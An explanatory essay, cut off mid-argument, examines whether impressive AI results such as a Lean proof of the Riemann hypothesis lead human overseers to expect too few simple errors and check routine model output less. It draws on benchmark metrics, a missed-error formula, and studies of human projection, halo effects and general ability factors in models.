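# Do impressive benchmark results lead overseers to miss a model's simple mistakes?

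## How a success on hard problems could lead to missed simple errors

An *overseer* of an AI system is a person who must accept, reject or correct its output, or decide how much of it to check. Few overseers have time to check everything, so they choose what to look at partly from a general sense of how good the system is. News of recent AI achievements influences that sense. The news is mostly about hard problems, whereas much of what overseers handle is routine. Striking successes could therefore lead overseers to underestimate how often a system fails at simple tasks, and so to miss elementary mistakes.

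Both kinds of result appeared in November 2026. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the spread of the prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. He had found it working with Claude, a model made by Anthropic. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In the same month Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, published a set of questions that most people find easy. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The correct answer is four, but models from more than one developer got it wrong.

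Kelly and colleagues do not name the models that miscounted, but Claude Fable 5.2, a public model in the same family as Alpöge's collaborator, failed 6.6% of its attempts across the whole set. Its failure rate in daily use is probably well below that, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong.

A *headline result* is a widely reported success on a hard task or benchmark, like the Riemann proof. A *simple task* is one that most people without special training would get right.

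### What overseers do

Overseers include programmers who approve a model's code before it goes into a product, editors who check its drafts for wrong names and figures, and paid raters who compare its answers. The developer trains the model on the raters' verdicts, so the model can learn to repeat a mistake they miss. Other overseers sign off the work of an *agent*, a model that carries out a multi-step job on a computer by itself, and they may see only the finished result.

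Agents have moved much skilled labour towards this last kind of oversight. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers run coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, while people still judge which results to pursue. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a similar change in academic software, where agents updated ageing research tools and much of the human effort shifted from writing code to verifying results.

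Simple errors are the easiest for an overseer to catch, because it takes no expertise to see that a total is wrong or that a "not" is missing. An overseer can still miss them by not checking the model's work.

### What a score measures

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is the share of those tasks that a system gets right under stated conditions, and the *error rate* on a stated kind of task is the share it gets wrong. Scores can differ greatly depending on the conditions, including how many tries the system gets. The usual score, *pass@1*, is the share of tasks solved on a single try. *Pass@k* counts a task as solved if any of k tries succeeds, while *pass^k* requires all k to succeed.

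If a system has a 90% chance of success on every try at every task, and the tries are independent, its pass@1 is 90%. Its pass@4, the chance that at least one of four tries succeeds, is 99.99%. Its pass^4, the chance that all four succeed, is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Kelly and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks measure the ceiling of a model's ability and so hide a lower floor of reliability. The floor is more useful to an overseer of routine work, where the same sort of job recurs hundreds of times.

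A headline result gives an overseer even less information, because it isn't a rate. Developers seldom announce failures, so outsiders don't know how many problems a system attempted. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". To measure a rate, they fixed in advance 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved 3% of them, and the other four systems solved none. Solving any open problem is remarkable, but readers could not have worked out the 3% rate from announcements. They also can't infer from that rate how well the model handles simple tasks, such as those involving mugs.

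### Why hard successes are a poor guide to easy tasks

A person's success on a hard task is a fair guide to their success on an easy one. Someone who can prove a theorem in number theory can count mugs, so an employer who has seen the proof doesn't need to test their counting. *Human difficulty* is how hard a task is for people, and researchers usually measure it as the share of people who fail. Ranking tasks by this measure works reasonably well for most people.

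AI systems do not follow that order. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes their abilities as "jagged". Leading systems answer expert-level questions in science and mathematics, yet struggle to count objects in an image, reason about physical space or recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. These abilities are jagged relative to human expectations, and might look quite regular if we ranked tasks another way, such as by how much similar material the training data contained.

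Models' abilities are also uneven within single occupations. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for agents doing AI research. The agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). A supervisor who applied one overall impression to all three jobs would misjudge at least two of them. Abilities vary within mathematics too. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, written in August before the Riemann proof, Gowers (2026) called ten new results from OpenAI "extraordinarily impressive". But he reasoned that models could not yet surpass people in every part of the subject, because they work so fast that there would otherwise have been a flood of results.

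In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that AI works through non-human mechanisms and that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring its cognition. If she is right, an overseer has no sound basis for assuming that a model that can write a proof can also count correctly. Her argument doesn't show that overseers make this assumption.

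### From the headline to the missed error

For a headline result to end in a missed simple error, three things have to happen, and any of them can fail to:

1. The headline result raises the overseer's belief about the system's accuracy on simple tasks.
2. That belief is higher than the system's actual accuracy on those tasks.
3. Because of the belief, the overseer checks fewer outputs or reads them less carefully, and errors pass that the overseer would otherwise have caught.

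A headline could make an overseer more confident in a system's accuracy on simple tasks through *carry-over of trust* or the *halo effect*. In carry-over of trust, the overseer uses a belief about the system's accuracy on one task as the starting belief about another. This can be sensible, for example when the tasks draw on the same skill. In the halo effect, one good quality raises people's judgement of separate qualities, as when a well-dressed witness seems more honest. The headline may also have no effect on the overseer's confidence. People may see advanced mathematics and invoice-checking as different kinds of task, or they may already assume that a computer never miscounts, which leaves little room for their confidence to rise.

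To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to read either a report that the system had solved a research problem or an unrelated news story, then ask everyone how many of 1,000 simple tasks the system would get wrong. The question would have to name the tasks, because a general rating of "trust" would mix admiration for the solved problem with expectations about simple tasks.

Even if the headline makes an overseer expect fewer simple errors, the new expectation could be correct. An overseer who used to expect errors in 10% of simple tasks, and who expects 2% after reading about the Riemann hypothesis, is better informed if the true rate is 2%. Trust is *calibrated* when the believed error rate matches the actual one, task by task. Checking this requires comparing the overseer's estimate with the error rate measured for the same work, on a fair sample of the outputs that overseer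 sees. A sample of questions picked because models fail them would make almost any overseer look overconfident.

The measurements also have to be recent. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best model's score on one test of reading analogue clocks rose from 13.3% to 66.7% in about a year, while people scored 89.1%. SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions, was meant to show ordinary people beating the best models, but its website no longer includes that claim. An overseer who learned a year ago which mistakes to expect may now trust a model too little on some simple tasks.

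A mistaken belief matters only if it changes what the overseer does, but a small shift in belief can change that a lot. Suppose a check costs $3 of someone's time, catches 80% of errors, and saves $250 for each error it catches. An overseer who believes that 2% of outputs are wrong expects each check to save 0.02 × 0.8 × $250 = $4, which is more than it costs. If the overseer comes to believe that only 1% are wrong, the expected saving falls to $2, and an overseer who follows the arithmetic goes from checking every output to checking none. In other workplaces the belief may make no difference, because a rule requires a second reader for every change, whatever that reader thinks of the model.

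To test how hearing about a system's success on hard problems affects checking, researchers would keep the outputs the same, plant known errors in them, and vary only what they tell overseers about the system. They would count how many outputs each person opens and how many planted errors each person reports. A survey showing that people who trust a system more check it less would not be enough, because people with long experience of a reliable system have good reason both to trust it and to check it less.

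Research on automation distinguishes three problems that can arise at this stage. *Over-reliance* is accepting a system's output when it is wrong. *Complacency* is checking a system less than its actual reliability warrants, so someone who only spot-checks a nearly perfect system is not complacent. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. An overseer with this bias might have the picture of the mugs in front of them and still accept the answer "five".

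### Counting the errors that pass

A short formula connects these behaviours to the number of mistakes that get through. Let a system produce n outputs with error rate e, so that n × e of them are wrong. The overseer checks a share c of the outputs. The *detection rate* d is the share of errors that the overseer notices among the wrong outputs they actually check. The overseer therefore catches n × e × c × d errors, and the number missed is

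M = n × e × (1 − c × d).

If a model produces 1,000 outputs with an error rate of 2%, it makes 20 errors. An overseer who checks 5% of the outputs and detects 80% of the errors in them catches 0.8 of an error on average and misses about 19. Checking 50% of the outputs reduces the number of missed errors to 12. The table shows these and other cases, all for 1,000 outputs.

| Error rate (e) | Share checked (c) | Detection rate (d) | Errors that occur | Errors that pass |
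|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 0.8 | 20 | 19.2 |
| 2% | 50% | 0.8 | 20 | 12 |
| 2% | 100% | 0.8 | 20 | 4 |
| 2% | 100% | 0.4 | 20 | 12 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.8 | 10 | 9.6 |

The number of errors caught depends on the share of work checked multiplied by the detection rate. Reading everything at half the usual detection rate therefore misses as many errors as reading half of it at the usual rate, but a manager who counts only completed reviews would not notice the lower detection rate. When an overseer checks only 5% of the work, the detection rate hardly matters, because even perfect detection would leave 19 of 20 errors.

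A news story cannot change e. It can change only the overseer's estimate of e, and through that estimate c and d. But error rates may well fall around the time headline results appear, and then less checking need not mean more missed errors. Suppose an overseer checks half of 1,000 outputs, the error rate is 2%, and each check catches 80% of errors. The overseer misses 12 errors. If the error rate falls to 1% and the overseer checks only 5% of outputs, the average number missed falls to 9.6. At that level of checking, the overseer would miss more errors than before only if the new error rate were above 1.25%.

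The formula assumes that errors are as common among the checked outputs as among the rest. An overseer who is good at spotting which outputs are likely to contain errors will catch more than the formula predicts. One who checks only the difficult-looking outputs may catch fewer simple errors, because these can be in outputs that nobody thought needed checking. The formula also leaves out the burden of false alarms.

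The Riemann proof was checked much more thoroughly than routine output. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate programs checked the argument. In the formula's terms, c was 100% and d was close to 1. Much of the confidence the proof deserves comes from that checking, and that part of the confidence doesn't extend to a summary or an invoice that no one has opened.

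### Four views

People who accept all of this can still disagree about what happens in practice. One view is that headline results make overseers expect too few simple errors, so they check too little. A second is that overseers' trust is mostly justified, because the systems that produce the headlines now also make few mistakes on ordinary simple tasks. A third is that simple errors put users off, so one absurd blunder reduces trust in a system more than a famous proof raises it. A fourth is that overseers miss errors because people watching a mostly reliable system stop looking closely, whatever they believe about its error rate.

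## The view that success on hard tasks inflates trust on easy ones

People who succeed at hard tasks usually succeed at easy ones too, so an overseer might assume the same of an AI system and expect too few simple errors. Each impressive benchmark result would then lower the overseer's estimate of the error rate on simple tasks, whether or not that rate had changed. On this view, even careful and skeptical overseers can make this mistake, because they judge the AI system as they would a person.

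*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a mathematical study of people working with AI, allows for practitioners who see strong benchmark results and expect similar gains on untested tasks, but it assumes this behavior rather than measuring it. Harvard economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) came closer to testing this idea in *Human Learning about AI*. They set out a formal model of how people form expectations about an AI system and tested parts of it on more than a thousand people.

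### The reasoning step by step

In the model, a person predicts whether a solver, human or AI, will succeed at various tasks. The person believes that the solver has a single hidden level of ability, θ, and that each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Designers of school tests make the same assumptions when they estimate a pupil's ability from a mixture of easy and hard questions.

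Some successes are better evidence than others. Nearly everyone can do an easy task, so a success there hardly separates able solvers from weak ones, whereas a success on a hard task separates them well. Dreyfuss and Raux express this as a condition on ratios. If θ′ is a higher ability than θ, and δ′ a greater difficulty than δ, then

p(θ′, δ′) / p(θ, δ′) ≥ p(θ′, δ) / p(θ, δ).

The ratio of an able solver's chance of success to a less able solver's is at least as large on the harder task as on the easier one. Failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one.

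This reasoning would suit an AI system too if the person knew which tasks were hard for that system. Few people do. Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people fill the gap with human difficulty, a habit they call *human projection*:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty.

λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. Suppose 2% of people would miscount the mugs in a picture and an AI system would miscount them 30% of the time. Someone with a λ of 0.9 would estimate the difficulty for the AI as (0.9 × 2%) + (0.1 × 30%) = 4.8%.

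A high λ can be sensible. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula from a person who first guesses that a task is as hard for an AI as it is for humans, then gets an imprecise hint about how hard it really is for the AI. The vaguer the hint, the more weight the person should leave on the first guess. By this logic, people who know little about a system will project human difficulty onto it the most.

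### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose an overseer thinks a new system is equally likely to be able or weak. An able system solves a hard task with probability 0.6 and an easy one with probability 0.99. A weak system solves a hard task with probability 0.1 and an easy one with probability 0.80. Before learning anything about the system, the overseer expects it to get (0.5 × 1%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 10.5% of easy tasks wrong.

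The overseer then learns that the system has solved a hard task. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts the probability of the able type at

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.857.

The expected error rate on easy tasks falls to (0.857 × 1%) + (0.143 × 20%) = 3.7%, although the overseer hasn't seen the system attempt any of them. The table shows how other evidence would change the estimate.

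| What the overseer learns | Probability of the able type | Expected error rate on easy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 | 10.5% |
| One success on an easy task | 0.553 | 9.5% |
| One success on a hard task | 0.857 | 3.7% |
| Two successes on hard tasks | 0.973 | 1.5% |
| One success on a hard task, then one failure on an easy task | 0.231 | 15.6% |

One hard success moves the estimate further than eight easy successes in a row would.

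Suppose that the system gets 10% of easy tasks wrong, however well it does on hard ones. The overseer's original guess of 10.5% was nearly right, and the news has lowered it to a little over a third of the true rate. Suppose also that checking a task costs $10 and catches 80% of errors, and that each error caught saves $250. A check is then worth $20 on average, but the overseer now values it at about $7.40, which is less than it costs, and so stops checking.

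The overseer's arithmetic is correct, but the overseer considered only a system that is good at everything and one that is worse at everything. Because the overseer never considered a system that is strong on hard tasks and mediocre on easy ones, no amount of evidence about hard tasks could lead to that conclusion. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call this a bias. A person who tracks one overall ability learns faster than one who keeps a separate record for every kind of task, but is less accurate when the system's abilities are uneven.

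Selective announcements can make the inference worse. The figures 0.6 and 0.1 are chances of success on one try at one task, but announcements seldom include the number of problems a system attempted, as Adamczewski and Bloom complained. Suppose the developer tried 20 equally hard problems, independently of one another, and would have announced any success. The able type would almost certainly have solved at least one, but the weak type would have done so 88% of the time. The announcement is therefore little evidence of ability, and the overseer should lower the expected error rate only from 10.5% to 9.9%. An overseer who mistakes it for a success on a single try will lower the rate to 3.7%.

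In the last row of the table, seeing one simple mistake lowers the overseer's trust by more than success on hard tasks raised it. This limits the argument, because inflated trust can last only where overseers rarely see simple mistakes, as when they have stopped checking.

Dreyfuss and Raux's model may not extend to the hardest tasks. They framed their ratio condition for tasks between primary-school sums and high-school problems, and they note that a different condition would apply to tasks so hard that even very able solvers almost never succeed. Proving the Riemann hypothesis may be such a task. If an AI system proved it, people might regard the result as a fluke or give much of the credit to the mathematician involved, and so learn less about the system's ordinary ability than they would from its success on a hard exam question.

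### What people expected of ChatGPT

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux measured how difficult people found 414 multiple-choice questions from an international test of school mathematics, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school. They recruited adults online to answer the questions, about 40 per question on average, and defined a question's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. They then asked ChatGPT (the August 2023 version of GPT-3.5) each question once. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but it missed around 20% of the questions at every level of difficulty, including questions that almost everyone answered correctly.

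In a separate experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's performance and 222 predicted a random person's. Each participant saw ten questions, tried to answer them, and stated the percentage chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had got each one right. Accurate predictions earned a small bonus. Neither group knew about the other, and the instructions never mentioned difficulty.

Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on questions that people find hard. For each extra percentage point of human difficulty, they lowered their estimate of its success by 0.32 points, compared with about 0.65 points when predicting a person's. They gave ChatGPT roughly a 90% chance of answering the easiest questions correctly and a 65% chance on the hardest, but its actual success rate was close to 80% throughout. They therefore expected about half as many errors on the easiest questions as ChatGPT made.

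Across all the questions, however, their average estimate was 80%, close to the actual 82%. They trusted ChatGPT too much on easy questions and too little on hard ones, and a survey of overall trust alone would have missed both mistakes.

The slope for ChatGPT was half as steep as the slope for people. Dreyfuss and Raux think much of this gap arose because participants believed ChatGPT was better at mathematics than a typical person, and high expectations flatten the slope, rather than because participants projected only in part. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people, the slope for people was −0.35, almost the same as the −0.32 for ChatGPT.

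People made those predictions before seeing any results, but the experiment also measured how seeing one result changed their predictions. Participants predicted ChatGPT's success on a question, saw how it had done on a different question that was either very easy or very hard, and then predicted again. Among the 386 people who saw a success, estimates rose by an extra 0.16 points for each additional point of human difficulty. The hard questions in this part were about 80 points harder than the easy ones, so a success on a hard question raised estimates by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one.

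This is the closest laboratory evidence here to the effect of a headline result, but it is seriously limited because participants made predictions only about hard questions. Dreyfuss and Raux chose hard questions because people's estimates for easy ones were already near 100% and had little room to rise. The experiment therefore didn't test whether success on a hard question raises expectations for easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux also note that success on one hard question may have raised expectations for another simply because the two were alike.

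Trust on easy tasks has little room to rise, which is a problem for the view as well as for the experiment. Still, in the worked example, a rise in expected accuracy from about 90% to 96% was enough to make the overseer stop checking.

### Handing over all the work

Dreyfuss and Raux also considered how projection would affect an employer who can assign each kind of task to either people or an AI system. Suppose the employer projects fully (λ = 1) and sees the AI outperform people on hard tasks. The employer concludes that the AI has more ability than people and must be better at easy tasks too, so the AI should do both. If the AI does worse than people on the tasks it gets, the employer concludes that it has less ability and assigns all the tasks to people. Once the employer's beliefs have settled, the employer never splits the work, even when splitting it would give the best results.

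They tested this in August 2024 with 60 mathematics questions, half easy and half hard. People succeeded on 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each, so the best policy was to assign the easy questions to people and the hard ones to the AI. Participants assigned the questions one by one, saw whether each assignment succeeded, and earned three cents per success. At the end, they committed ten questions of each kind to people or to the AI.

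One group worked with "Morgan", an AI with a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group worked with a nameless "black box". Dreyfuss and Raux expected people to project less onto the black box because it seemed less like a person. In the Morgan group, 34% of participants ended up giving the AI all the work, compared with 15% in the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55% split the work in the best way, compared with 73% in the black-box group. Someone who gave Morgan all the work could expect about 1.2 additional errors on the ten easy questions.

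Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the difference between 34% and 15% is about eleven people. The result also comes from a second attempt. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box reduced the share who handed over everything but did not lead more people to the best split, apparently because many had misjudged which questions were hard for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux then labelled the questions as grade-school or high-school level and repeated the study. The black box lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, which alone could have discouraged some of them from handing over everything, but the gap was still about 20 percentage points after adjusting for those expectations.

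Even with Morgan, more than half of the participants found the best split within 60 rounds, so projection seems to have misled only a minority. Overseers may learn more slowly, because they seldom get clear feedback on every output or labels showing how hard each task is for humans. The study also didn't measure missed errors, because participants decided who should answer a question, whereas overseers decide how closely to read an answer.

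### What still holds now that GPT-3.5 is history

GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and its failure rate on school mathematics is no guide to that of 2026 systems. The particular mismatch that Dreyfuss and Raux measured may no longer exist. If a system gets 99.9% of easy questions right, people can hardly overrate it on those questions, however they form their expectations.

The finding about people depends less on the system. Participants in the prediction study stated their expectations before they saw ChatGPT answer any mathematics questions, so the slope came from their own assumptions. Dreyfuss and Raux found a related habit among parents judging the mistakes of a different chatbot. Such assumptions will mislead people about any system whose failures don't follow human difficulty, and some recent systems still fail in that way, as they did on the coffee-mug questions. The size of the slope may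 well have changed. When the researchers measured it in December 2023, the public had had ChatGPT for only about a year. People who have since seen AI systems make mistakes about clocks and mugs may project human difficulty onto them less.

Evidence from other systems supports the idea that people credit an AI with a single ability. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated how many questions a partner had got right. Some had a human partner and some an AI, and the researchers matched the two for accuracy on each topic. Participants who never saw their partner's scores expected an AI to beat their own score by an average of 3.0 points, and another person to beat it by 0.8.

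Other participants saw their partner's true score after every set. They noticed that an AI partner was better at some topics than others, but they expected its results on different topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's, when in fact the two were similar. After 16 sets, their estimates for each topic were still too close to the AI's overall average. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) likewise describes users who form one overall picture of an AI system and apply it to different tasks. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues compared topics, not levels of difficulty, so their result concerns trust that carries over from one subject to another, whereas an overseer who trusts a model with an invoice because it succeeded at a proof is generalizing from a hard task to an easy one.

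### The halo effect

Dreyfuss and Raux describe people who draw a conclusion from evidence about ability. The halo effect could inflate trust with much less reasoning, if admiring a proof makes an overseer think well of the system that produced it.

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the effect in 1920, in a study of how army officers rated their men. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives some of the figures. One judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets for intelligence and physique had a correlation of 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Ratings of general ability as an officer and of skill at flying had an average correlation of 0.67. Thorndike thought these figures were too high for such different qualities, and concluded that a rater's general opinion of a man had influenced all the ratings.

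Correlations like these can't prove a halo effect, because clever cadets may really have been fitter. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, made that objection to much of the earlier research and ran an experiment instead. They showed each of 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same Belgian lecturer, who was warm and enthusiastic in one and cold and distrustful in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. His accent irritated about half of the first group and a large majority of the second. Another 34 students watched the films without sound and rated his looks and mannerisms almost equally in both, so the difference did not come from how he looked on screen.

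When Nisbett and Wilson asked some of the students whether liking the lecturer had affected their other ratings, most said no. Students who had seen the cold version tended to believe the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him. If overseers are no better at observing their own judgement, asking them whether a headline result has influenced them will not tell us much.

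Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak halo effect from a strong one. In the weak form, people guess at qualities they know little about. An overseer would assume that unopened outputs are fine and check fewer of them, which would lower the share checked, c. In the strong form, people misjudge qualities they can observe for themselves. An overseer would read a wrong output and accept it, which would lower the detection rate, d.

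The lecturer experiment is evidence for the strong form, but only in matters of taste, such as whether an accent is charming, where people can reasonably differ. Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall that is somewhat closer to an overseer's job. Male students gave an essay higher marks when they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was poor. But marking an essay still depends far more on taste than checking a sum does.

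Some impressive facts may produce no halo. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, a later experiment, people who had heard that a lecturer was warm rated him as a more effective teacher and a more humane and humorous person. Half of the participants were also told that he was a professor of social psychology and half that he was a professor of physical education, but this made no difference to the ratings. An impressive benchmark result is more like a credential than a warm manner, so this finding counts against the view that such a result produces a halo. But he was a professor either way, and the difference in prestige may have been too small to matter.

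### Trust from an unrelated subject

*Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people's opinion of someone in one area distorts their judgement of that person's skill in another, even when they can observe that skill directly. Participants judged whether coloured shapes were "blaps" and, between shapes, said whether they agreed with political statements. After each answer, they saw the answer of one of four sources. On shapes, they also learned whether the source was right. Participants thought the sources were other people, but the researchers had programmed them to agree with the participant on politics either 80% or 20% of the time, and to be right about shapes either 80% or 50% of the time.

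Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how competent each source was with shapes. In a final stage they sorted more shapes and could choose whose answer to see. They expected a bonus for good performance, so they had a reason to choose the accurate sources. The table gives the results of the original experiment, with 97 people, and of a repeat with 101.

| Agreement on politics | Accuracy on shapes | Rated competence, original / repeat | Share of choices, original / repeat |
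|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 75 / 72 | 33% / 33% |
| 80% | 50% | 69 / 67 | 30% / 27% |
| 20% | 80% | 63 / 62 | 24% / 23% |
| 20% | 50% | 56 / 58 | 13% / 18% |

In the original experiment, political agreement raised a source's rating for shapes by 12 or 13 points. Being right 80% of the time instead of 50% raised it by only 6 or 7. When an inaccurate source disagreed with them about a shape, participants changed their answer 57% of the time if the source shared their politics and 42% if it did not.

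The repeat confirmed that people rated like-minded sources as more competent and chose them more often. It did not confirm the original's most striking result, that participants chose a like-minded source no better than chance over an accurate one with opposing views. That difference shrank from six percentage points to four, and the smaller difference could be due to chance. Each experiment also excluded more than a third of participants because they could not reliably say which sources were more similar to them. People who had paid less attention to the politics might have shown a weaker effect.

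In these experiments, agreement rather than expertise influenced how people judged a source's skill with shapes. No source had achieved anything remarkable, so the experiments don't show whether people would trust a great mathematician too much about shapes. They do show that an irrelevant fact can distort people's view of a skill even after they have seen 20 marked examples of it. Many overseers have fewer marked examples than that for any one kind of simple task.

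### From human experts to AI systems

Research about people applies to AI only if overseers form impressions of software much as they form impressions of people. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) review evidence that they often do in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. People who treat an AI system as a social being judge its competence and character from a few cues, some of them irrelevant, as they would judge a stranger.

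Current products may encourage this. Many chatbots display a running account of their "reasoning" that resembles someone thinking aloud. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that such displays make users more likely to commit the fallacy of composition, which here means inferring broad competence from success on a narrow task. They add that users defer to a human-like system only if they also believe it knows more than they do, since people don't defer to every human they meet. A headline result could give users that belief. Their paper offers an argument rather than an experiment, but the study with Morgan is consistent with it.

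The comparison with halo and spillover experiments is weakest on how the two tasks or traits are related. In those experiments, a judgment about one thing affects the judgment of something unrelated, as when warmth affects how people rate an accent, or politics affects whom they trust about shapes. A person who takes a physicist's advice on diet makes the same kind of mistake. An overseer, however, infers from success on a hard task that a model can do an easier one, and for people that inference is usually sound. The experiments therefore support this view only indirectly. Stronger evidence comes from Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that people judge AI by how difficult tasks are for humans.

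A successful proof is also a different kind of cue from a warm manner or shared politics. Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in a system's performance from trust in its morality, such as whether it seems sincere or well-intentioned. The lecturer's manner and the sources' opinions are mostly evidence of whether someone is likeable or on one's own side. A proof is evidence only of performance, and people may respect it without liking the system more.

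Some overseers may not think of the system as a person. Lack and colleagues point out that people don't normally credit a calculator or a clock with expertise, and that they learn how far to trust a machine mainly by using it. Overseers who regard AI as a tool may therefore infer little from a headline about its benchmark results. Even people who do generalise seem to do so only within limits. Dreyfuss and Raux cite work by Vafa and colleagues in which people carried expectations about an AI system from mathematics to physics, but not to literature.

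Finally, a product name such as Claude or ChatGPT covers many systems, whereas a human expert is one person. The system that solved a research problem may have had far more computing time than the one that drafts an overseer's invoices, or may be a model that the public cannot use. Overseers who know this have a good reason to disregard headlines about the result, but others may credit the product they use with another system's success.

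## The view that the trust is mostly earned, tested against failure rates on simple tasks

An overseer who checks a model's routine work less after reading that it has solved a research problem may be right to do so. Someone who holds this view need only claim that simple errors have become too rare to be worth the effort of looking for, even if models still make some.

### Scores that rise together

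A model that beats another on one benchmark usually beats it on others too. Researchers study this pattern with a method from intelligence testing. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then find the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. If this sum captures most of the difference, that is evidence of a *general factor*. Psychologists infer a similar factor in people because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the rest.

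The general factor looks stronger in models than in people. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one sum of the scores accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The usual figure for people is 40–60%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

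The 90% figure may be too high. It comes from principal component analysis, which, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out, doesn't account for errors specific to one benchmark, such as trouble with its answer format. The 75% figure comes from a method that does. Any sample that mixes weak and strong models also tends to show a large general factor, whereas an overseer usually chooses among a few recent models that differ much less. And some abilities are barely correlated, with a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming benchmark and a hard test of general knowledge.

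A general factor also describes how models rank, but an overseer needs to know a model's error rate. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on a hard benchmark and 90%, 95% and 97% on an easy one. The two sets of scores are almost perfectly correlated, but the best model still gets 3% of the easy tasks wrong.

Standard benchmarks may not reveal much about simple tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its 75% figure as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing, and offers tests of more basic abilities instead. The simple questions that Kelly and colleagues collected for *Humanity's First Exam* cover some of what those benchmarks miss, and stronger models generally did better on them too. Claude Fable 5.1 failed 14.3% of its attempts, while its successor, Fable 5.2, failed 6.6%. Larger models mostly beat smaller ones from the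 same developer, although Google's mid-sized Gemini 4 Neon did slightly better than its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon. An overseer who hears that a new model is better at hard problems therefore has some reason to expect it to make fewer simple mistakes than the old one.

### Whether tasks that are easy for people are easier for models

A few years ago, language models improved less on easy tasks than on hard ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023, drawn from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and the open project BLOOM. The tasks were adding numbers, unscrambling words, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions and rearranging information such as a schedule. The researchers scored each task's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on the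 percentage of people that survey participants expected to fail it.

Newer models gave more correct answers overall, but they improved mainly on the harder items. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on items of medium and high difficulty but showed no clear improvement on easy ones. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest items right. Zhou and colleagues describe models that could add 50-digit numbers but failed at "Add 3913 and 92". The one clear exception was GPT-4 on science questions, which it answered almost perfectly up to medium difficulty.

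They suggest that developers caused this pattern by training models on increasingly difficult material and aiming for high benchmark scores, which a model can reach without getting all the easy items right. The newer models also left fewer questions unanswered and more often gave plausible but wrong answers instead. An overseer can see at a glance that a model hasn't answered, but has to check a wrong answer to find the mistake.

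All of this evidence comes from older models. Unlike current models, the 32 models did not reason at length before answering, and the improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 shows that failures on simple tasks can now fall quickly. But for several generations, models became much better at hard tasks without becoming dependable on easy ones, so an overseer can't assume the recent improvement will continue.

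Another of the 2024 findings supports overseers who trust models on simple tasks. In nearly every model family and kind of task, models made fewer mistakes on the tasks that people found easier. But Dreyfuss and Raux found that ChatGPT missed about a fifth of their school mathematics questions at every level of difficulty.

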